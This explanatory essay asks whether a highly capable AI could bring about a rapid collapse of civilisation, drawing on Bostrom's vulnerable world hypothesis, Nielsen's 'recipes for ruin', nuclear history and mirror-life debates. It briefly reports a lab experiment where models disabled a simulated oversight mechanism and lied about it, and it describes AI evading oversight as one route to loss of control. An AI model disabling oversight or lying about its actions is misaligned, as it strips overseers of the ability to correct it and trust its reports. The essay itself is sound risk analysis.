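# Could a Highly Capable AI Bring About a Rapid Collapse of Civilisation?

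## What is the argument, and what would count as a quick collapse?

Some researchers and philosophers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring down civilisation within years or even days. Part of the worry concerns technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing or global governance changes radically. He did not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The rest of the worry concerns AI itself. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, raised the prospect of machines escaping human control, and experts still disagree about it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider human extinction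 a plausible result, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

The argument is that civilisation is only a few technical steps from being able to destroy itself, and that a sufficiently capable AI could take those steps faster than society could respond. "Sufficiently capable" here means that the AI system, or many copies of it, outperforms the best human teams at research, planning and hacking. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious or hateful. A system that pursues a badly specified goal or obeys a murderous user could do as much damage as a malevolent one.

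### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

A disaster kills or impoverishes many people, but the surrounding society can still bury its dead, repair the damage and carry on. Most of the worst events in living memory were disasters in this sense.

Civilisational devastation is far larger. Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population of about 8.2 billion is roughly 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. The Great Depression falls well short of the economic threshold, since it probably cut world output by no more than 15 per cent, and most of the lost output had returned a few years later. Nuclear war could plausibly pass the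 threshold. Kemp, in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, cites estimates of more than five billion casualties from a full-scale exchange, and the death toll would be high enough if only a quarter of those people died.

Civilisational collapse is a rapid, lasting and widespread loss of the population, institutions and supply systems that keep a complex society going. If 1.2 billion people died but the remaining seven billion kept governments, farms, ports and power stations working, the world would be devastated, but civilisation would not have collapsed. The loss must reach essentially the whole world, as stated in *Civilizational collapse*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Even the complete failure of one state would not qualify.

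Scholars disagree about what a collapsing society loses. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, quoted in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025), defined collapse as "a rapid and decisive loss of an established level of socio-political complexity". University College Cork's *What is societal collapse?* points out that this definition would include the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century, which most people would celebrate. Steel, Belotti and colleagues, in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, instead define collapse as a reduction of collective capacity that results in a pervasive and hard-to-reverse loss of basic functions. Their definition is more useful for assessing an AI catastrophe, because whether water, food and medicine reach people matters more than whether ministries still formally exist.

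Human extinction, in which no one remains alive, is much harder to bring about than collapse. People are spread across the world, and some depend little on global supply, so an AI that wrecked the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors. A scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that this would not be easy. Extinction could also be slow. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) projects that if births stopped everywhere at once, world population would fall from 8.1 billion in 2024 to 4.5 billion in 2064 and 0.48 billion in 2104, and the last people would die after about 109 years.

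Permanent loss of human control is a different outcome, because everyone might survive it in comfort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The loss is permanent only if regaining control is impossible. AI systems might bring this about by evading or disabling oversight, or people might hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise includes cases in which AI systems gradually accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. Such a gradual handover would be momentous, but it would not be a quick collapse.

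An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A collapse from which survivors rebuilt after two centuries would be appalling, but it would not be an existential catastrophe.

### How quick is quick?

The speed of a catastrophe depends on how the damage spreads. Malicious software and faults in a power grid can spread within hours or days. Epidemics take weeks to months, because each round of infection takes time to produce the next. Famine and war usually kill people over years. Even a collapse over years would be quick compared with some of the collapses historians describe, which took generations.

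One catastrophe can unfold over several of these timescales. A power grid might fail in an afternoon, shortages of clean water and medicine would follow over days and weeks, and hunger over months. A fast trigger can therefore start a much slower loss of life, which leaves time for rescue. Deaths could cross Bostrom's threshold within weeks, but his economic test can't be applied until output has been depressed for more than ten years.

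Speed determines whether anyone can respond. Sienicki and Sienicki divide a response into detecting the danger, understanding it, deciding what to do and intervening. If the damage takes hours, the response depends almost entirely on the staff on duty and on existing protections, such as automatic cut-offs, which can act before anybody understands the problem. If it takes weeks, health authorities can test, isolate and treat people. If it takes years, governments can ration food, change which crops are grown and negotiate. A late response can still prevent further harm, but switching off the source does not reverse effects that have already spread.

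The pace at which new AI abilities arrive is separate from the speed at which an AI could do damage, and each needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the interval between important capability changes reaching deployment, τ_AI, with the time people need to assess each change and put an adequate response in place, τ_response. When τ_AI is shorter than τ_response, safeguards may fall behind. They may also hold, because existing restrictions might already cover the new ability or a developer might delay deployment until further controls are ready. Even if development is fast, the damage may not be. An AI could in principle find a dangerous technique overnight that takes years to use, or prepare for years and do its harm in a day.

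Bostrom writes that if somebody suddenly found an easy means of mass destruction and word of it spread, it might already be too late to save civilisation. A slower arrival would allow for warning incidents, which cause limited harm and reveal a danger early enough for people to respond. He expects that the ruin of a few great cities would create strong public support for drastic measures, and that without such plain evidence the will to act might never form.

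### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for a rapid AI-caused collapse has five premises:

1. Devastating options lie a few technical steps ahead of what people can do now.
2. A sufficiently capable AI could take those steps.
3. It could take them faster than defences adapt.
4. The damage would spread widely and last.
5. Someone, or the AI itself, would cause it.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If the first is false, there is nothing devastating within reach that even a brilliant AI could find. If the second is false, human researchers have to work out the missing steps at a human pace. If defences adapt in time, the dangerous option no longer works well enough. Damage that stays local or is quickly repaired would be a disaster, perhaps a terrible one, but not a collapse. A means of destruction may also go unused. As Bostrom notes, nobody has used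 a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, although the Cold War arsenals peaked at some 70,000 warheads.

Doubts about the individual premises accumulate. The chance that all five hold is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If, for illustration, each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the product is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. This calculation can also make the argument look weaker than it is, because the premises tend to become more likely together. An AI far ahead of the best human teams would make both the second and third premises more likely, and it might find options that no human has thought of, only one of which would need to work.

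Evidence for one premise may not support the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. This is only weak evidence for the fifth premise, because the instruction invited ruthless behaviour. The experiment involved no devastating technology, no race against defenders and no damage outside the laboratory, so it gives no reason to accept the first four premises.

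### Who or what would cause it

The fifth premise leaves the cause open, and the possible causes call for different safeguards.

An AI might act on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for this: the AI must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are and what the AI can access and has permission to do. An AI with access to cloud computing infrastructure has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both use the same underlying model.

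People might instead use an AI to help carry out a massacre, even if the system works exactly as its makers intended. The relevant measure is uplift, the difference between what a person can do with AI and what the same person can do with ordinary tools and information. When the user is the danger, training the AI to follow its user's wishes more closely does not help, but limiting who can use it and what it will help with might.

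In an accident, nobody intends harm. Designers may leave something important out of a system's goal, conditions in use may differ from those in testing, or a company that fears its competitors may deploy a system too early. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system can do its assigned task very effectively and cause exactly the consequences its designers wanted to avoid.

These causes also overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, which would combine a human decision with an AI acting on its own. Each cause makes different premises harder to defend. Misuse makes the fifth premise easier to believe, because people with murderous aims already exist, but they must still turn an AI's help into physical action. An accident requires no motive, but nothing steers it towards the worst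 available damage, whereas an intelligent adversary could choose its targets and timing.

### From a first event to a lasting outcome

The fourth premise contains a chain of events, which Sienicki and Sienicki set out in a conceptual preprint. An initiating event disrupts one organisation, network or service and may at first look manageable. The disruption then spreads, because communications need electricity, logistics needs communications, and food distribution and health care need logistics. Feedback begins when later failures hamper the repair of earlier ones, as when a telephone outage slows the engineers trying to fix it. Coordination then breaks down, and a country that still has fuel, spare parts and skilled people cannot bring them together. The outcome lasts only if the survivors also fail to restore what they lost.

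Spare capacity, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures can stop the chain of failures at any point, unless the original failure has disabled them too. Baum (2018) likewise treats a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of global civilisation.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it proves permanent. Let C stand for a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Let E stand for any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of human control. Let Q be the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

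P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The first term covers permanent outcomes that accompany a catastrophe. The second covers those that occur without one, such as a gradual and irreversible handover of decisions to machines. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome afterwards is 90 per cent, the first term is 1 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is but differ greatly on how likely extinction is, because they disagree about Q.

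Those percentages are made up to show how the calculation works. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate no probabilities and report no experiments of their own. Their equation follows from the ordinary rules of probability and holds for any numbers, so it cannot show that any of these outcomes is likely.

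## Why might a few more inventions be enough to devastate civilisation?

The first premise of the argument is that devastating options lie only a few technical steps ahead. This could be true even if nobody ever built a highly capable AI. Bostrom makes the fullest case for taking it seriously. He compares research to pulling balls out of an urn, where each ball is a possible invention. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Some have been grey, which covers moderate harms and mixed blessings, such as the discovery that led to nuclear weapons. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because there is no way to un-invent something. Bostrom thinks that humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful technology policy.

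He admits the picture is crude. Some inventions must come before others, researchers sometimes get hints of a ball's colour before they draw it, and many people reach in at once for money and prestige.

### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in September 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy as "moonshine". Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Energy was never the obstacle, and the physicist Michael Nielsen estimates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity.

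Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he would have struggled to persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If he had convinced the US government, it could have closed the physics departments. The physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have guessed the secret. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently.

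The government might next have tried to remove the ingredients. It could not have abolished metal, but it could have banned glass and seized batteries, though people would have hidden some. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, the survivors live without glass or electricity, and the authorities execute people for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. Even then, any society that recovered would face the same danger once it relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

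The story is invented, so it is not evidence that such an easy weapon exists, but it shows how much the control of nuclear weapons has depended on luck. Treaties and export controls have kept these weapons in few hands partly because fissile material happens to be scarce. They could have done little if the ingredients had been in every kitchen.

### The hypothesis and its conditions

In terms of the urn, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that at least one of the balls is black. Bostrom expects such a ball to bring devastation only if civilisation remains in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

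1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

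Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but even if it is, civilisation could survive. He thinks that extremely effective policing, based on constant surveillance, and strong global governance would together protect the world against most black balls. He counts this as one reason to want such powers, but people must weigh it against the danger of tyranny. He gives no overall verdict. A period of vulnerability can also end without any change in government, for example if somebody invents an affordable way to limit the damage.

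The worry is older than Bostrom's definition. LessWrong, a discussion site, traces it to a 1945 speech in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society must destroy itself. Ten years later the mathematician John von Neumann wrote in *Can We Survive Technology?* that "for progress there is no cure". Earlier writers had mostly feared governments, but the computer scientist Bill Joy (in 2000) and the astronomer Martin Rees (in 2003) drew attention to what individuals and small groups might do with new technologies. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) accepted that solving AI control would only delay the need for global coordination, but he still thought the problem well worth solving.

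### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. A technology can be harder to use and still create this vulnerability if each use does more damage. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. Most cities would probably escape, so this might not amount to a civilisational vulnerability. If the same effort could produce a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, he thinks somebody would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

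In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so. One example is a "safe first strike" in a nuclear war. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because neither expected to find all of the other's missile submarines. Many strategists think this kept the Cold War stable. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped fairly lightly, and each would have been afraid to wait. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could have the same structure, if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a less careful rival.

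A Type-2b vulnerability involves many people who each do slight damage. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so the world faces a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C. No single driver or factory makes much difference, and each has a reason to keep emitting. Bostrom suspects that a small incentive would be enough to cause this kind of harm. If an action would devastate civilisation once half the world's people took it, a saving of less than 1 per cent of income might persuade that many to do so. This type least supports fears of a rapid collapse, because harms such as emissions usually build up slowly.

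Type 0 covers accidents, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and the people who use it reasonably expect it to do more good than harm. Bostrom's example is a particle-physics experiment that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could contain an error, as the calculations for the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test did. If rivals knew about a danger and went ahead because each feared losing a race, Bostrom would class it as Type 2a, since better coordination could have prevented it.

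### What happens when more people have the means

Type-1 vulnerabilities depend heavily on how many people have access to the technology. Let N be the number of groups able to cause devastation, and let p be the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If the groups act independently, the chance that one particular group does not cause devastation is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does is therefore

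P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.1 per cent. Ten groups would then create a risk of about 1 per cent a year, and 1,000 groups a risk of about 63 per cent, even if no group became more reckless or skilful. The risk also accumulates over time, so ten groups would create a total risk of nearly 10 per cent over ten years. Bostrom notes that when many actors can each take a step on their own, the chance that at least one of them takes it approaches certainty as their number grows.

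The risk can be much lower if the groups' chances are linked rather than independent. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that the dangerous technique works at all, and that if it works each group has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing devastation with it. Each group's overall chance in the first year is still 0.1 per cent, but the combined risk from 1,000 groups is about 10 per cent instead of 63 per cent, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the technique works for none of them. A scarce ingredient that every group needs would link their chances in a similar way.

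The groups will also differ. The first ten with access might be well-guarded government laboratories, while the next thousand might include people far more willing to use the technology but less capable of doing so. One attack may change the odds of another by inspiring imitators or provoking a crackdown. Imitation matters most when devastation requires many attacks, as it would with easy nukes.

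Bostrom finds it plausible that the apocalyptic residual includes more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people today. He argues that reducing their number would help surprisingly little. If a technology let an average person kill at least a million people, the number that person could kill might be about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Devastation could therefore require anywhere from one willing user to more than a thousand. Halving the residual would prevent disaster only if the number required fell between the new total and the old one, so Bostrom guesses that it would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

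### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen is most interested in the black balls that are cheap and simple. He calls them "recipes for ruin", meaning recipes that are easy to carry out, nearly impossible to govern, and could end humanity or at least do catastrophic damage.

A civilisation might be close to such a recipe without suspecting it. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread sands of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in inert magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But anyone who could make a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the grains alight. Magnesium burns so hot that it can break down carbon dioxide and use the oxygen, which would let the fire spread across the sands. The inhabitants' main protection would be their ignorance of chemistry, which ordinary scientific progress would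 remove. Nielsen made only basic checks on the chemistry, so the planet is only a sketch of a vulnerable world.

In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen argues that deep understanding is inherently dual-use, which is a reason to expect more dangerous discoveries as science advances. Someone who learns to control a biological process to help patients can often use the same control to cause harm. Quantum mechanics contributed to semiconductors, new materials and molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. It is hard to see how physicists could have provided the benefits without the danger.

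He admits that a dial that turns both ways is a poor picture of a nuclear weapon, which depends on a chain reaction that either takes off or doesn't. He also thinks that whether deeper understanding leads to more good than harm is an empirical question. Dual use is a good reason to expect more dangerous abilities, but a recipe for ruin must also be cheap, simple and hard to stop, and a dual-use discovery may be none of these.

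Nielsen now prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In his account, the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he thinks, bioengineering has plausibly made world-changing destruction possible for smaller actors at much lower cost. Vulnerability also depends on institutions and defences, so the same discovery could be ruinous in one society and manageable in another.

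Nielsen's main fear about superintelligent AI is that it will find recipes for ruin, which he considers very likely. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he adds that such an AI might quickly find recipes that people would otherwise have needed centuries to discover, or would never have discovered. These are his own judgements, and he says that people from other scientific backgrounds often have very different intuitions.

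### Objections and replies

The most obvious reason to doubt the hypothesis is that humanity has survived every invention so far. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, suggests that there can be at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones. This estimate relies on past inventions being a fair sample of future ones. Nielsen points out that for most of history people lacked the means for even medium-scale destruction, so the harmless inventions of that period are weak evidence about powerful ones. Some societies have also not survived. Bostrom notes that the ships and weapons Europeans invented acted much like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

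Because of survivorship bias, humanity's survival so far may be very weak evidence about the risk of extinction. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so people will always find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous their world is. The problem is much milder for devastation. If an invention had killed 15 per cent of humanity, the survivors could have recorded it, so the absence of any such event is real evidence about that risk.

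Getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war may still be only weak evidence that the risk was low. Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war, while Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the risk was always very low. Someone who at first gave equal weight to a 50 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of avoiding it should, knowing that it was avoided, now favour the more reassuring figure by only about two to one.

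Nielsen disputes the similar argument that if a catastrophe were easy to set off, it would have happened by chance long ago. Even billions of years of random mixing in nature have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules, whereas a researcher who understands the chemistry can look for the dangerous ones directly.

Nielsen calls the optimistic alternative the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation almost inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. As worded, this hypothesis and Bostrom's claim could both be true if invention led to the death of a fifth of humanity but not to the end of civilisation, and Nielsen does not present them as exact opposites. He believed something like the Friendly World Hypothesis for most of his life, and he thinks many technologists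 assume it without argument.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that if every dangerous invention has an antidote, as a cheap vaccine might be to a biological weapon, then faster research on many fronts should produce that antidote sooner. But an antidote that arrives after an irreversible disaster is useless, and even a timely one protects nobody until people have made and distributed it. Bostrom wants researchers to develop protective technologies first where they can, and he allows that for some dangers, destruction may keep its advantage over protection even when technology has matured.

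In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson asks for data showing that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage. Many people claim this about guns, germs, hacking and other means, but he had yet to see a data series that showed it for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

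Hanson's point counts against the view that access to mass destruction is already widening, and so against Nielsen's description of the present. It counts less against Bostrom's hypothesis, which is about some future level of technology. A black ball would break the trend, so a flat trend beforehand would give no warning of it. Records of past killings also show only what people did, which may be less than what they could have done.

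Hanson adds that extreme and unlikely scenarios are a poor guide to policy, because stronger government has extreme risks of its own. The EA Forum essay agrees, and notes that states and empires have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people. This is a serious objection to Bostrom's remedy of global surveillance, but not to his hypothesis, because the world could be vulnerable even if the remedy would make matters worse.

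Very few people want to kill millions, and those who do are seldom very competent. Nielsen accepts this objection, but he regards Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, as unusually competent and fears that AI could make groups like it much more common. He also thinks the desire to dominate other people is far more common than the desire to end the world, and that it would drive rivals to build dangerous capabilities. The objection is a reason to choose a low value for p in the access calculation. It does not apply to Type 2a, where a government might strike out of fear, or to Type 0, where nobody means any harm.

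People might see the danger coming, as they sometimes have before. Scientists working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, gave up the work and warned others about it. Governments responded to the ozone hole with the Montreal Protocol and to the spread of nuclear weapons with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nielsen expects dealing with problems as they arise to work well in the short term, but this requires new capabilities to arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

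Experts can also be badly wrong. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Foreseeing a danger does not guarantee restraint either. Szilard recognised the danger years in advance, and the warning he and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt helped start the project that built the bomb.

Finally, the hypothesis is very hard to test. It covers every technology that people might ever invent and sets no date, so a black ball may remain in the urn however long civilisation goes unharmed. Nielsen observes that even drawing one would not show that the disaster had been almost inevitable. He thinks people can still judge how plausible the hypothesis is from what they know about fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics, all of which would have been hard to predict.

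Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't say when a black ball would be found, which is a particular problem for the argument about AI. The hypothesis would be true even if the nearest black ball were three centuries of research away, whereas the argument's first premise requires one within a few steps. A sufficiently capable AI might do three centuries of research much faster, but it would still have to take every step. Supporting the premise therefore requires evidence about particular technologies and how much work it would take to develop them from what people can do now.

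## How often has a small technical step opened a large danger?

When people say that devastation is only a few technical steps away, they may mean different kinds of step. A conceptual step leads from what scientists already know to the idea behind a new danger. A practical step leads from that idea to a working device or organism. A third step leads from one working device or organism to mass harm, which might take factories, aircraft and thousands of copies, or almost nothing if the invention reproduces by itself. The argument for a rapid collapse holds only if all three steps are short.

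### Nuclear weapons

Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but did not know which element would sustain one. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium nuclei split, and less than seven years later, in July 1945, the United States tested an atomic bomb. That short interval makes fission the strongest historical case for the premise.

The practical step took little time but enormous effort. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of the money went on plants to produce fissile material. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the Americans. Spies helped, but Bostrom notes that the Soviets would have succeeded within another year or two without them, so keeping the design secret could have delayed them only briefly.

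Eighty years later, the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is still getting the fissile material. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a way to make a bomb that was so easy he preferred not to describe it. Nielsen reports that McPhee's book prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a bomb from such a design. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and experts believe that no non-state group has ever had any. Amateurs came close to a workable design decades ago, but they could not build a bomb without fissile material. By the same reasoning, an AI that could design a bomb would be little help to a group without the material, but an AI that found a much easier way to produce it would remove the main protection.

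Even a working atomic bomb was some way from devastating civilisation. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed roughly 200,000 people, and 15 per cent of the world's population at the time was more than a thousand times that number. The superpowers needed many more years and thousands more warheads before they could threaten deaths on that scale.

### What scientists missed and what they got right

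Experts can be wrong about a weapon they designed themselves. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly believed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would be inert. The excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion, according to Nielsen. The fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people and killed some of them, although the number of deaths is disputed.

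In the Castle Bravo test, one overlooked reaction made the yield two and a half times what was expected. But this was a superpower's bomb, built to be enormous, and the United States had already tested a device of about ten megatons in 1952. The test is good evidence that outstanding scientists can miss a dangerous effect, though much weaker evidence that such an effect can turn something ordinary into a means of devastation.

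Physicists had considered a far worse surprise in 1946, when they investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They correctly concluded that it could not. Nielsen is glad that they were wrong about the lithium rather than the nitrogen.

Luck may have mattered less than that suggests, because a yield calculation is easier to get wrong than one that rules out a runaway fire. Designers predicting a yield have to account for every reaction that matters, but to rule out a runaway fire they only have to show that the hot gas would lose energy faster than the burning could supply it. If the margin is wide, that conclusion can hold despite some errors. Physicists who considered whether a particle accelerator might create dangerous strange matter also had a check that depends less on theory. Cosmic rays have been hitting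 the Moon for billions of years, some in collisions more energetic than any accelerator can produce, and have not destroyed it. Biologists have no comparable check for an organism that has never existed.

A mousepox experiment published in 2001 fits the premise better. Researchers in Australia altered the virus to try to make mice infertile, as a form of pest control, and accidentally produced a virus that could kill even vaccinated mice. Both the conceptual and the practical step were short, since the researchers made a deadlier virus without intending to and without anything like the Manhattan Project. The experiment is weaker evidence that the step to mass harm would be short, because mousepox does not infect people and the deaths of caged animals are little guide to how far a virus would spread outside the laboratory.

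### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Mirror life would reverse both. Scientists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

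Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that mirror bacteria might escape many immune defences and natural predators (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans. Most had been sceptical at first, and some had long hoped to create such bacteria themselves. The group expected drugs and resistant crops to offer only partial protection, because nobody could deploy them throughout the wild.

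If they are right, the step from one working organism to mass harm could be very short. But Adamala and colleagues thought that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. James Smith, one of the 38, gave a range of 10 to 30 years in a talk summarised in *Mirror life at the crossroads*. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board, quoted by BBC Science Focus, concluded that the ability was growing and that further progress could widen the range of people who might attempt it.

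Some specialists think the alarm is overdone. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He considers it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early-stage research. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, told the American Association of Immunologists that the *Science* article exaggerated the danger. He wanted a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs that might work (AAI, 2025).

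Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, give Perrin some support. Some natural bacteria contain mirror-image amino acids, and mammals can make antibodies against them, so the immune system would not be completely defenceless. They also point out that scientists have never studied most microbes, and that if mirror life already existed undetected, the biosphere might be able to cope with it, though they have no evidence that it does exist. They still expect important parts of the immune response to fail, and they conclude that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits. Hardly anyone argues that scientists should make the organism, so most of the disagreement is about how near and how severe the danger is, and about which preliminary research to restrict.

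Adamala and colleagues recommended a ban on efforts to create mirror bacteria and asked funders not to support such work. They also wanted controls on some of the necessary components, but no new restrictions on mirror-image medicines. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Its policy does not restrict most purely computational research, nor does it ban privately funded work, because such a ban would require further legislation.

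RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that governments cannot handle this danger in the usual way, by watching a technology develop and managing the harms as they appear. Once a viable mirror organism existed, the knowledge of how to reproduce it could spread quickly, and containment might be impossible, so there might be no warning incident. Imperiale and Casadevall observe, however, that scientists are debating mirror life well before any dangerous experiment, whereas the dispute over enhanced influenza viruses began only after researchers had made some.

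The case for the danger from mirror life still rests on analysis and on experiments with single molecules. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* reports that experts convened by the British government in January 2025 noted that people will not understand many of the risks unless mirror life exists. Mirror life is therefore a serious but unconfirmed candidate for a black ball, and creating it would take more than a few easy steps from present abilities.

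### When money, scientists and intent were not enough

Aum Shinrikyo is a good test case for what a determined private group can do. By the mid-1990s it had recruited more than 10,000 people, many of them educated and some with significant scientific expertise. After its attempt to win political power failed in 1990, its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had been predicting. They started chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium.

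The Aum cult succeeded in making nerve gas. The historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, wrote that police found enough of it to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands. It never released most of its gas, and the four million figure would be right only if every lethal dose reached a different person, which no attacker can arrange. Making the gas still left Aum a long way from mass harm on that scale.

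Its biological programme did much worse. The cult repeatedly attempted biological attacks but, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. Richard Danzig and colleagues also judged the programme a failure in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Nielsen calls the chemical and biological efforts "especially successful", but this is true only of the chemical one.

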